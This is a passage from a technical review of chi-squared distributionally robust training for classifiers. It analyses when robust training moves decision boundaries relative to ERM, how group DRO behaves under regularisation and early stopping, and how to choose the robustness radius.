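Progress is slow up to r = 20 because the worst-case weighting puts more weight on the misclassified members of both groups. In this example, most of B is on the correct side of the boundary even under ERM, and some of A is on the wrong side. If everyone in a group had the same loss, all the weight could go to B at a radius of 19. At r = 20, the boundary classifies about 90% of A and 64% of B correctly.

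### What changes when training also chooses the slope

Logistic regression can change its slope, so it can reduce large losses by making its scores less extreme. In this example, that is almost all exact robust training does.

When B is 5% of the data, unpenalised ERM puts the boundary at 1.98, and exact minimisation of the robust objective with η = 0.56 puts it at 1.97. The slopes differ much more, at about 14 for ERM and about 1 for robust training. Both methods misclassify a member of B whose features sum to 1.6, and whose true label is therefore positive, but the loss is about 5.3 under ERM and 0.9 under robust training. The robust objective therefore improves a great deal even though this person's predicted label is still wrong.

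Flatter scores also give A more influence over the boundary. At a slope of 1, a correctly classified point still counts if it is within 0.29 of the boundary, compared with 0.02 at a slope of 14. About half of group A has a loss above the cut-off at the flatter slope. Because A has this much influence, B gets only about a sixth of the worst-case weight. This is more than three times its 5% share of the data, but far too little to move the boundary to the midpoint.

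Exact robust training at this cut-off would therefore classify about 97% of A and 60% of B correctly, much as ERM does, but the reported figures were 78.0% and 76.6%. The mismatch is just as clear in the 80/20 dataset, where the exact boundary is 1.88 and the reconstructed one is 1.70. Unlike the 60/40 result, these two robust boundaries are at the midpoint or on the permitted side of it, so the symmetry argument alone would not have revealed a problem.

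A larger radius does not help when the slope is unconstrained. With B at 5%, once the radius exceeds about 2.9, the ball contains a reweighting under which the sum of the features has no linear relationship with the label. The best linear model under that reweighting gives everyone a probability of one half. Any other linear model would do worse on it, so none can have a lower robust risk. The slope is then zero and there is no boundary. A larger radius therefore moves the boundary towards the midpoint only when something else, such as a constraint on the parameters, keeps the slope away from zero.

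These calculations concern the logistic loss. The 0-1 loss ignores the slope altogether, and the same example behaves differently under it.

### What could have moved the robust boundaries

Each of the three reconstructed robust boundaries is about 10% to 12% closer to zero than the ERM boundary for the same dataset. This suggests that something pulls the threshold towards zero regardless of each group's share of the data, possibly a penalty on the intercept or training that stopped too early.

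The threshold equals minus the intercept divided by the weight on the feature sum. A penalty that includes the intercept pulls the intercept towards zero and so lowers the threshold. *Beyond Static Classification* (Peet-Paré, 2022), a master's thesis that reports the same experiment, adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to each example's loss. Its account of the experiment does not give λ or specify whether θ includes the intercept.

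The size of the effect is hard to explain this way. Shifting the robust boundaries by the observed amount would take a λ of roughly 0.25, and a penalty that strong would also have pulled ERM's boundary below 1.4. ERM's boundaries show almost no sign of a penalty. The ten-feature version used λ = 0.0001, which would have had a negligible effect here. A penalised intercept could explain the results only if the penalty was much stronger in the robust runs than in the ERM runs.

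Unfinished optimisation would also leave the threshold too low, provided that training started with parameters near zero. Positive and negative labels are equally common, so the first steps increase the weights on the features and leave the intercept almost unchanged. The threshold starts near zero and rises as the intercept changes in later steps. For a model with three parameters, 15,000 epochs should be plenty, but neither document reports whether the robust loss had stopped falling. In a separate experiment on credit data, Peet-Paré notes that using a fixed step size and number of epochs gives only approximate solutions, though they should be very close to the optimum.

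Random variation between gradient steps could add to the error, because the boundary is sensitive to small parameter changes when the slope is small. At a slope of 0.5, changing the intercept by 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.2. But such variation would move the boundary up as often as down, and all three robust boundaries are too low.

Group B has the smaller feature values, so anything that pulls the threshold towards zero also pulls it towards B's side and raises B's accuracy. If B were centred at (1.3, 1.3) instead, the same pull would have moved the boundary away from B and lowered its accuracy. Repeating the experiment with B in that position, or with the features shifted so that they average zero, would separate the effect of the robust weights from the effect of the training procedure.

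## When do the two methods give the same boundary?

In the two-group example, exact robust training left the linear boundary almost where ERM put it. Three theorems by Hu and colleagues help explain why the two methods often agree. They apply to any f-divergence ball, including the chi-squared ball. Later work added the case where the model fits the training set perfectly.

### Under the 0-1 loss, both methods rank classifiers alike

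The 0-1 loss has only two values, so the worst-case weights need only two as well: a high one for mistakes and a low one for correct predictions. The robust risk then depends on the classifier only through its error rate p. For the chi-squared ball it is

R_rob = p + √(r p(1 − p)) if p < 1/(1 + r), and 1 otherwise.

This is the earlier formula for a group's share of the total weight, with the mistakes as the group.

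Hu and colleagues prove that the robust risk rises with the error rate until it reaches 1. Suppose a second classifier makes more mistakes than the first. Take the total weight that the first classifier's mistakes receive and spread it over the second classifier's larger set of mistakes. All the weights are now closer to 1, so the divergence is smaller, and the unused part of the radius allows still more weight on the mistakes. The second classifier therefore has the higher robust risk. (If its error rate already exceeds the first classifier's robust risk, the result is immediate.)

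The table applies the formula to the two-group example with group B at 5% of the data.

| Boundary t | Error of B | Overall error | Robust 0-1 risk, r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 41.0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 1.9 | 36.8% | 10.2% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 31.4% | 18.0% | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |

B's error falls from row to row, while the robust risk rises or stays at 1. At r = 19, the robust risk is an upper bound on B's error. Moving the boundary from 2.0 to 1.7 lowers B's error from 41% to 25% but raises this bound from 0.64 to 1. Minimizing the robust risk therefore favors the boundary at 2.0, which is worse for the minority.

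At t = 2 and r = 19, each misclassified member of B has a weight of about 31, and B as a whole has about 65% of the total weight. Robust training still favors t = 2 over t = 1.7 because the worst-case weights cover mistakes in both groups. At t = 1.7 there are twelve times as many mistakes, most of them in group A. A larger radius does not reverse this preference. Above about r = 48, every classifier has a robust 0-1 risk of 1, so the criterion no longer distinguishes between them.

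Hu and colleagues point out that choosing a model setting, such as penalty strength, by its robust 0-1 risk amounts to choosing it by its ordinary error rate, even when training uses another loss.

The theorem assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same features. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the matching result for conditional value at risk, which for the 0-1 loss is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. It also shows that the result may not hold for a classifier whose predictions are randomized. If five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of them are right on every example, then any one of them has a loss of 1 on its worst 10% of examples. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90%, but no example has an expected loss above 0.2.

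Randomizing also lowers the robust risk in the two-group example. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the boundary is 2.0 or 1.4. Anyone whose features sum to between 1.4 and 2 has a 50% chance of a wrong answer, and 41% of each group is in that range. Both groups therefore have an expected error of 20.5%, compared with 24.9% at the midpoint. At r = 19, the robust risk is 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the best fixed boundary. However, the overall error is 20.5% instead of 2.1%, and two people with identical features may get different decisions.

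### With unlimited flexibility, both methods find the Bayes boundary

Training uses a surrogate loss, which distinguishes between small and large mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the two methods still give the same boundary if the model class contains every possible function and the training distribution is known exactly. Both produce the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the more probable label for each set of features. The surrogate must be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising its average at a single point gives the more probable label there. The logistic and hinge losses both qualify.

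Suppose 70% of the people with certain features are positive, but the classifier gives them all a score of −1. The logistic loss is 1.31 for the 70% and 0.31 for the other 30%. Changing the score to +1 swaps the two losses, so only 30% have the higher one and the worst-case average loss cannot rise, whatever the radius. A fully flexible model can make this change without altering its scores for people with other features, whereas a linear model would have to change some of those scores too.

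The proof in the paper uses the weights instead. If a robust classifier predicted the less probable label somewhere, the worst-case weights there would have to be larger on examples with that label. But those examples have the lower loss, so moving some of their weight to the others would raise the average loss without raising the divergence. The original weights therefore could not have been the worst case. This argument covers every robust solution wherever the worst-case weights are positive. Where they are zero, the theorem guarantees only that one of the robust solutions is Bayes-optimal.

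In the two-group example, the groups have different correct labels only when the features sum to between 1.4 and 2. At a sum of 1.7, the two groups' bell curves have the same height, so 5% of people with that sum are in B, the same as in the population. The proportion is highest at the bottom of the range, at about 11%. At every sum in this range, most people are therefore in A and negative, so the Bayes boundary is exactly 2. It would stay there for any minority share below about 29%.

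Robust training changes the predicted probabilities even when the predicted class stays the same. A fully flexible model trained by ERM with the logistic loss gives someone with a sum of 1.7 a 5% probability of being positive. Robust training with a loss cut-off of 0, which corresponds to a radius of about 3, raises this to 23%. Both probabilities are below one half, so the prediction is negative either way. At a radius of about 12 or more, the ball contains a reweighting that has equal numbers of positives and negatives at every sum between 1.4 and 2 and puts no weight outside that range. Giving everyone a probability of one half is then optimal, so there is no boundary.

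If the group can be identified from the inputs, ERM and robust training both give a flexible model a separate threshold for each group, which removes the conflict. A feature that is only correlated with group membership has to be strong evidence of it. At a sum of 1.7, the feature would have to be more than 19 times as common in B as in A before either method predicted "positive". Under these conditions, better inputs help the minority group, while changing the weights does not.

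### Robust training as ERM with a steeper loss

For real models, which have limited flexibility and data, Hu and colleagues show that every robust solution is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. At such a point, the gradient of the average steeper loss is zero.

At a robust solution, the weighted average of the examples' gradients is zero. Each weight depends only on the example's loss and never falls as the loss rises, so it can be written as h(ℓ) for some non-decreasing function h. Now define a new loss whose slope, as a function of the old loss, is h. Its gradient for each example is h(ℓ) times the old gradient, so the plain average of the new gradients is zero at the same point. For the chi-squared ball, h(ℓ) is proportional to (ℓ − η)_+, and the new loss is proportional to

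(ℓ − η)_+².

The fixed-cut-off procedure from Hashimoto and colleagues minimises this loss. With η = 0.56, a mistake at a margin of −4 has 4.9 times the loss of a mistake at −2, compared with 1.9 times under the ordinary logistic loss.

If the original loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, the solution is a global minimum of both objectives. The new loss is also classification-calibrated if examples on the boundary still have some weight. Hu and colleagues call this condition mild, and it always holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose worst-case weights are never zero. It can fail for the chi-squared ball, where the cut-off must be below 0.69, the logistic loss on the boundary. The cut-off of 0.56 in the two-group experiment meets the condition. Hashimoto and colleagues used 0.95 in one simulation, which is too high because giving everyone a score of zero would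 already bring the squared excess loss to zero.

Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training, like ERM, is a search for the best classifier for the training distribution, and that the steeper loss mainly makes it more sensitive to outliers. The first claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because two calibrated losses can have different minimisers when the model class is restricted, and the theorem does not bound the difference. One example is the shift in the linear boundary at a fixed, steep slope, which occurs only because a linear model cannot follow the Bayes rule and adjust its score separately at each point.

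The theorem also helps explain why the method looked better in the median example than it does for classifiers. In the median example, success was measured by the training loss, so lowering the worst-case loss was the whole aim, whereas the aim with a classifier is to make fewer mistakes.

All three results depend on the ball allowing each example's weight to change separately, so they no longer hold if the weights can vary only between whole groups, as in group DRO.

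### Models that fit the training set perfectly

An overparameterised model has more parameters than training examples and can often classify all the examples correctly. If its loss on every example is also close to zero, every weighted average of those losses is close to zero too, and robust training has almost nothing left to reduce.

Such a model can still misclassify many new examples from the minority group. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is an extreme case. In the two-group example it makes no mistakes on the training set, but a new member of B with a sum between 1.4 and 2 is usually closest to a member of A. With plenty of data, the classifier gets about 38% of B and 2% of A wrong. Reweighting the training points has no effect on it, because it uses only their positions and labels.

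The logistic loss complicates the argument, since it is never exactly zero. Once a linear classifier separates the training data, training keeps increasing its parameters to make the loss smaller, and the boundary depends on the direction in which they grow. Without weights, that direction is the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the largest possible gap between the boundary and the closest training point:

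maximise the smallest y_i⟨θ, x_i⟩ over all θ of length 1.

Byrd and Lipton observed in 2019 that the effect of example weights fades as training continues. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this formally, including for learned example weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explained that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, which does not change the widest gap between the classes.

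The tail of the loss shows how the effect fades. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is about e^(−m), so an example with weight w contributes

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 19 therefore acts like a reduction of 2.9 in the margin, which has a large effect when margins are around 3 but hardly any when they are around 300. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) similarly argues that the constant some methods add to the scores of rare classes becomes negligible as the parameters grow.

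Robust weights change during training, so results for fixed weights do not automatically apply. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends those results to methods that repeatedly reweight the examples. For linear models with the logistic loss and linearly independent inputs, it proves that if the training loss goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges, that direction is the maximum-margin one. The proof requires every weight to stay above some positive level, so it does not cover chi-squared training when weights fall to zero, as they can.

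A direct argument closes this gap for the best classifier of a given size. Let the parameters have length at most B, and let γ* be the largest margin possible at length 1. The robust risk is at most the highest loss and at least the average loss, which is no less than 1/n of the highest. The maximum-margin classifier, scaled up to length B, has a robust risk of at most e^(−Bγ*). A classifier whose smallest margin is Bγ, with γ at least 0, has a robust risk of at least e^(−Bγ)/(2n). To do as well, it needs

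γ ≥ γ* − log(2n)/B.

As B grows, the last term vanishes and, for any radius, the robust classifier approaches the maximum-margin one. The weights can stay very uneven, but they stop affecting the boundary.

Zhai and colleagues give an even simpler argument for regression with squared loss. Each training step changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, and when the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly. Every reweighting method that reaches zero training loss from the same starting point therefore reaches the same model. They trained a 784-parameter linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also prove a version for very wide neural networks, but networks in that theoretical limit behave much like linear models and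 may be a poor guide to ordinary ones.

### Regularisation and early stopping

The obvious remedy is to stop the model from fitting the training set perfectly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this with group DRO on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most appear against a matching background. In CelebA, it detects blond hair, which is rare among the men in the photographs. In MultiNLI, it detects whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are a misleading clue. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test set.

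| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard settings | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly. Their test results were almost identical on two of the datasets, as the theory predicts. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO did 17 points better despite perfect training accuracy. This does not contradict the theorems, which describe linear or extremely wide models after unlimited training.

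A strongly regularised model can't fit every training example, so the training method affects which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. Part of the gap in the table is therefore due to ERM getting worse. But early-stopped group DRO also beats fully trained ERM, by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

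The penalty has to be strong to make the methods' boundaries differ. On Waterbirds it was 10,000 times the usual value. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a penalty allows the training error to get close to zero, a wide network's predictions stay close to those of an unpenalised one. In their six-image experiment, the three methods still agreed with a penalty of 0.1 and differed only with a penalty of 10. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty did not help the language model they used for MultiNLI.

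Methods that train without group labels are just as sensitive to tuning. *Just Train Twice* reports results for conditional value at risk training tuned in two ways. With the settings that gave the best average accuracy on validation data, worst-group accuracy was 62.0% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA. With the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, it was 75.9% and 64.4%, but choosing those settings required group labels on the validation set. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty and more training, and reweighting stops working under those conditions.

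Early stopping works because weights affect the order in which a model learns, even if they do not affect the solution it eventually reaches. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

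In a simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of its signal in the labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the signal distinguishing common classes is √R times as strong. With R = 10, ordinary training (ERM) therefore takes about three times as long to learn the distinction between rare classes. Weighting examples by one over the square root of their class size makes the learning speeds roughly equal but doesn't change the final model. Those weights were computed from known class sizes, whereas chi-squared training would have to identify rare examples by their high losses. This is plausible early in training, when the model has learned the common classes but not yet the rare ones.

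### Losses for which the weights still matter

Wang and colleagues argue that weights lose their effect because of the logistic loss's exponential tail, not because of overparameterisation. They replace the tail with one that falls like 1/m^α, where m is the margin. A weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its effect does not fade as margins grow. For linear models on separable data, they prove that training converges to the direction that minimises the sum of w_i/m_i^α, so the direction depends on the weights.

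They then study two classes in very high dimensions, where the majority has τ times as many examples as the minority. With α = 1 and minority weights of about τ³, the bound on the test error goes to zero in the large-sample limit they consider. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier's error on a balanced test set is at least 1/8. The minority examples need margins τ times as large to make up for being τ times rarer. Training points in such high dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so multiplying a point's weight by w multiplies its margin by only the cube root of w, which is why the weights grow as τ³. In experiments with neural networks, the reweighted new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy, the standard multi-class version of the logistic loss, by up to 9% in test accuracy.

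Chi-squared weights would not achieve this, even with the new loss. In that high-dimensional setting, unweighted training gives all the examples nearly the same margin, and so nearly the same loss, which leaves the worst-case weights all close to 1. The minority needs a lower training loss than the majority, but a method that raises weights only where losses are high does not push the minority's loss below the majority's. The weights have to be based on the known class or group sizes.

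Another option is to keep the network's learned features fixed and retrain only its last layer. That layer often has too few parameters to fit every example, so the loss weights can matter again. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose them in this setting.

### What has to hold for the boundaries to differ

Chi-squared robust training gives the minority a better boundary than ordinary training only if training uses a surrogate loss, the model cannot bring every training loss close to zero, and no single boundary in the model class can serve all the groups well. The second condition usually means a small model, a strong penalty or early stopping. A quick check is to look at the highest training losses once training ends. If even those are tiny, changing the radius is unlikely to change the boundary much.

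These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the boundaries to differ. The linear version of the two-group example meets all three, yet robust training lowered the worst losses by flattening the scores, with almost no change in the boundary. The boundaries can also differ without any conflict between groups, because a few mislabelled examples with very high losses are enough to move the robust boundary. That shift may not benefit the minority.

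## How large should the robustness radius be?

A radius of 1/α − 1 is enough to cover every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population. The best-known formula gives a much larger radius, which can put less weight on the minority than a moderate radius would. Smaller radii often work too, but no general formula gives the best radius, so researchers usually choose it by experiment.

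### The guarantee and two radius formulas

If the ball contains a group's own distribution, the robust risk R_rob is an upper bound on the group's average loss, however the model was trained. Each mistake has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the group's error rate is at most R_rob/0.69. For example, a robust risk of 0.2 limits the error rate to about 29%. The bound on the error rate is uninformative when the robust risk is 0.69 or more.

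The radius of 1/α − 1 derived earlier is large enough to contain any group with share α. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a larger radius, (1/α − 1)², because their proof allows every example to have the maximum weight. A group's relative weight is at most 1/α on any example, so its squared deviation from 1 is at most (1/α − 1)², and so is the average. But at most a fraction α of the population can have the maximum weight.

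Overlap between groups reduces the required radius further. In the two-group Gaussian example with group B at 5%, many members of B have the same features and label as members of A. Numerical integration gives a radius of about 10 to include B's distribution, compared with 19 for a group of the same size that doesn't overlap with A.

The published proof also has a gap for groups larger than half the population. For these groups, an example with zero weight has a squared deviation of 1, which is more than (1/α − 1)². The gap doesn't matter in practice, because the smallest of two or more non-overlapping groups is never more than half the population.

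### A mismatched constant

The constant in the paper's training formula makes the radius larger still. Hashimoto and colleagues use

C = √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²),

although their definition of the ball calls for √(1 + (1/α − 1)²). As noted earlier, the extra factor of 2 belongs to the divergence with the 1/2, so it doubles the radius.

| Group share α | Tight radius, 1/α − 1 | Published radius, (1/α − 1)² | Radius implied by the published constant | Smallest slice fully protected at the implied radius | Radius giving two groups equal weight |
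|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 361 | 722 | 0.14% | 4.26 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 162 | 0.61% | 1.78 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 32 | 3.0% | 0.56 |

The published radius and constant come from the paper, and the other columns follow from the formulas. The smallest protected slice is 1/(1 + r). The last column assumes that everyone within a group has the same loss and that the minority's is higher. Its values come from solving α + √(rα(1 − α)) = 1/2 for r, which gives r = (1/2 − α)²/(α(1 − α)).

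*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the mismatch. It uses the divergence with the factor of 1/2 and sets ρ = ½(1/α − 1)², so its constant, √(1 + (1/α − 1)²), is correct for the published radius. The mismatch reappears in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Chen, 2024), where the training algorithm uses the larger constant. That paper applies the method to predicting the time until an event such as a death.

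The guarantee still holds with the larger constant, because the bigger ball also contains the group. But the α that a user enters no longer matches the size of the groups that training protects. A user can get a chosen radius r from code with this constant by entering α = 1/(1 + √(r/2)). For r = 9, which covers every 10% group, α is 0.32.

### When the bound is close and when it is loose

The bound is close when losses differ mainly between groups, and loose when a group with a low average loss has a long tail of high losses. To see how loose it can be, suppose the minority is 10% of the population and all its members have a loss of 1. The majority consists of another 85% of the population with a loss of 0.1 and the remaining 5% with a loss of 4. The majority's average loss is 0.32, so the minority is the worse-off group.

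| Radius | Minority's share of the weight | Share of the majority's tail | Share of the other majority members | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 17% | 26% | 57% | 1.26 |
| 9 | 31% | 67% | 2% | 3.00 |
| 19 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 |

At the tight radius of 9, the robust risk is three times the minority's actual risk, and two thirds of the weight falls on the better-off majority. At the published radius of 81, the minority gets no weight, so training would have to reduce the majority's largest losses before it helped the minority.

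Mislabelled examples can form such a tail. If 1% of the examples are mislabelled and all have the same loss, higher than that of any other example, they take all the weight once the radius reaches 99. The published constant for a 10% group implies a larger radius, 162. To address this, *DORO* drops a fixed fraction of each batch, the examples with the highest losses, before computing the weights. The user has to guess that fraction, and the dropped examples can include some from a minority group with high losses.

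A long tail in the minority has the opposite effect. Suppose everyone in an 80% majority has a loss of 0.5. In the 20% minority, a quarter have a loss of 1.7 and the rest have 0.1, so the average is also 0.5. At r = 4, the tight radius for a group of this size, the minority still receives 48% of the weight, all of it on the quarter with high losses. Training can then keep reducing those losses at the majority's expense until the minority has the lower average loss. A long tail cannot explain the overshoot in the 60/40 version of the two-group example, because both groups there have the same spread.

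Conditional value at risk at level α gives a closer bound than the chi-squared ball, because its cap of 1/α on the weights is a stricter condition. Zhai, Dan and colleagues, in *DORO*, and Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, prove this ordering for the published radius. It also holds for the tight radius, since weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/α have a mean square of at most 1/α. In the example with the majority's long tail, the average loss of the worst 10% is 2.5, compared with a robust risk of 3.0 at r = 9. But a closer bound is not always a better training objective. Li and colleagues point out that when α is small, each training step uses very few examples, which can make the model less accurate.

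Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, make a related objection to divergence balls in general. For a model that may be used on populations with a different mix of two groups, they calculate the smallest Kullback–Leibler ball that covers every mix in a given range. The table shows their radii, with the corresponding chi-squared radii, (π − p)²/(p(1 − p)), added for comparison, where p is one group's share in training and π is the share furthest from p in the range.

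| Group share in training | Shares from 10% to 90% | Shares from 20% to 80% | Shares from 30% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | KL 1.15, chi-squared 3.06 | KL 0.83, chi-squared 2.25 | KL 0.58, chi-squared 1.56 |
| 30% | KL 0.79, chi-squared 1.71 | KL 0.53, chi-squared 1.19 | KL 0.34, chi-squared 0.76 |
| 50% | KL 0.37, chi-squared 0.64 | KL 0.19, chi-squared 0.36 | KL 0.08, chi-squared 0.16 |

Taturyan and colleagues argue that balls of this size also contain distributions in which the features and labels within each group differ arbitrarily from the original. They call the bound uninformative because the worst case then reflects changes unrelated to the mix of groups.

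The concern that a large radius makes the robust risk uninformative is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on the classifier's error rate. At a chi-squared radius of 3.06, the robust 0-1 risk is 1 for any classifier with an error rate of about 25% or more. For a classifier with 5% error it is 0.43, which is still informative. Varying only the group shares avoids the problem but requires group labels.

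### Why a smaller radius may be enough

The guarantee bounds the group's loss, but training may produce a good model even at a radius too small for the bound to hold. In the median example, training reaches the estimate with the lowest worst-group risk at a radius of 1.78, while the guarantee for a 10% group requires a radius of 9.

A large radius can also produce a model that satisfies the guarantee but is useless. In the linear two-group example with B at 5%, exact robust training at radius 19 gives everyone a predicted probability of one half. The guarantee then only limits B's logistic loss to at most 0.69, which is no better than a coin toss.

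It can therefore help to train at one radius and check the result at another. After training at any radius, one can compute the robust risk at radius 1/α − 1 on held-out data, without group labels, to estimate an upper bound on the loss of every group with share α or more. Conditional value at risk at level α gives a tighter bound from the same losses.

For training, a sensible search range is from zero to the tight radius for the smallest group of concern. The search can start at the equal-weight radius, which is only a rough guide because real losses vary within groups.

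### Which group share to assume

Both formulas require a value for α, which is hard to know when the groups are unknown. Hu and Chen treat it as a setting for the user to choose. If the chosen α is larger than a group's true share, the guarantee covers that group only in combination with others, when their total share is at least α. For example, with α at 10%, the guarantee covers the combined average loss of two 6% groups, but one may still do much worse than the other.

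Li and colleagues suggest estimating the share with randomised response, a survey method that protects privacy. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and answers "female" for heads or "male" for tails. A single answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but the overall frequency of "female" answers, β, is 1/4 + α/2, so

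α = 2β − 1/2.

The added noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 participants and a true share of 10%, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so an estimate within one standard error of the true share could put the tight radius anywhere between about 7 and 13. The survey also cannot measure a group that nobody thought to ask about.

### Choosing the radius without group labels

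Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose the divergence and radius an important open question. They offer two heuristics, both using variation in the available data as a stand-in for the unknown groups.

The first splits the data by the value of the outcome:

1. Sort the training examples by outcome and divide them into five groups of equal size.
2. Hold out 20% of each group and pool the rest for training.
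3. Train a model for each candidate radius and divergence.
4. Score each model by its average loss on the worst of the five held-out sets, and keep the model with the lowest score.

The second heuristic is to train on the main data and keep the settings with the lowest loss on a small extra sample from a population known to do worse than average.

They tested the heuristics on simulated linear regression with two features and 1,000 training examples. In one simulation, a hidden minority made up 10% of the data. Splitting by outcome lowered the minority's loss while raising the average loss very little.

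In the other simulation, each person had a hidden value G between 0 and 1 that determined how the features related to the outcome. The test group had G = 0, which never occurred in training. Splitting by outcome gave a compromise between average and minority loss that the authors call somewhat conservative. Tuning on 100 extra observations with G = 0.5 did well on the test group with little loss in average performance, even though they were far from G = 0.

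These results are encouraging, but the problems were easy. The outcomes had little noise, and about 7% of the training population had a G below 0.1, so the training data contained many people similar to the test group.

Splitting by outcome is also less suitable for classification. With two labels, it produces only two groups, the positives and the negatives. In the two-group Gaussian example, all of A's errors are in one class and all of B's are in the other, so scoring by error rate would favour a boundary that makes equal numbers of errors on A and B. ERM's boundary already does this, and robust training is supposed to improve on ERM's boundary.

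Duchi and Namkoong also mention grouping examples by their losses. With five equal groups, scoring a model on its own highest-loss fifth is the same as using conditional value at risk at level 0.2. This avoids the problem with two labels but again favours whichever group has the longest tail.

A later variation creates artificial shifts from the features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses t-SNE, which places similar examples close together, to arrange the members of each group along a line. It holds out the top fifth and then the bottom fifth, training on the remaining 80% each time, and picks the radius with the best minority accuracy on the held-out parts. This method needs group labels but no data from the shifted population.

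### Choosing the radius with labelled validation data

If a validation set has group labels, one can train without group labels at several radii and keep the model with the best worst-group accuracy on that set. Chen and colleagues did this on WILDS, the benchmark collection that includes CivilComments. They tried 21 evenly spaced settings from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 for the chi-squared method and 0.05 for conditional value at risk. The two values are not directly comparable because each method has its own size parameter.

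This approach measures the quantity of interest directly, and it can make a large difference, as in the *Just Train Twice* results for conditional value at risk.

However, choosing the setting well does not give every method good worst-group accuracy. Chen and colleagues also trained a model without group labels on a mixture of the average loss and a smoothed maximum loss. With the setting that was best for the worst group on validation data, the model's test accuracy was 89.9% on average and 18.5% on the worst group.

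Choosing the radius with group-labelled validation data loses part of the method's advantage, because someone has to decide which groups matter and find out who belongs to them. A group without labels does not affect the choice. A fair comparison should also give other methods the same labels, since ordinary training could use them to choose its penalty or stopping time.

Small groups make the choice of radius noisy as well. A validation set of 2,000 people contains about 100 members of a 5% group. If the true accuracy on that group is 75%, the estimate has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. When 21 settings are compared on so few people, the best score is partly due to luck. The radius may also make little difference, as Kim and colleagues found for worst-group validation accuracy on one tabular dataset.

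*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on the true worst-group risk for group DRO when the robustness penalty is tuned on validation data over a continuous range. The bound depends on the size of the smallest training group, and the proof assumes strong convexity, which rules out most neural networks.

### How much data a large radius needs

A larger radius makes the robust risk harder to estimate because the risk depends on fewer examples. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on 0.5% of the population and 0 on everyone else. A sample of 1,000 people would contain about five people with a loss of 1, but three or seven would not be unusual. At r = 1, the estimated robust risk is 0.06 with three such people and 0.09 with seven. At r = 99, it is 0.55 with three and 0.84 with seven.

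Duchi and Namkoong prove that for bounded losses and a fixed chi-squared radius, the error from using a sample of size n falls as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Some divergences in the same family allow more extreme reweightings and have slower rates. One has a rate of n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

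The rate is more informative than the explicit bound. For losses between 0 and M, a radius of 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound for a single fixed model at roughly 90% confidence is about 3.5M, which is larger than any possible error. It does not fall below M until there are about 150,000 examples. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the formula is little help in choosing a radius.

Levy and colleagues show more clearly how the radius matters. Their bound on the bias of a random sample, mentioned earlier for minibatches, is a constant times

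B √((1 + r/2) log n / n),

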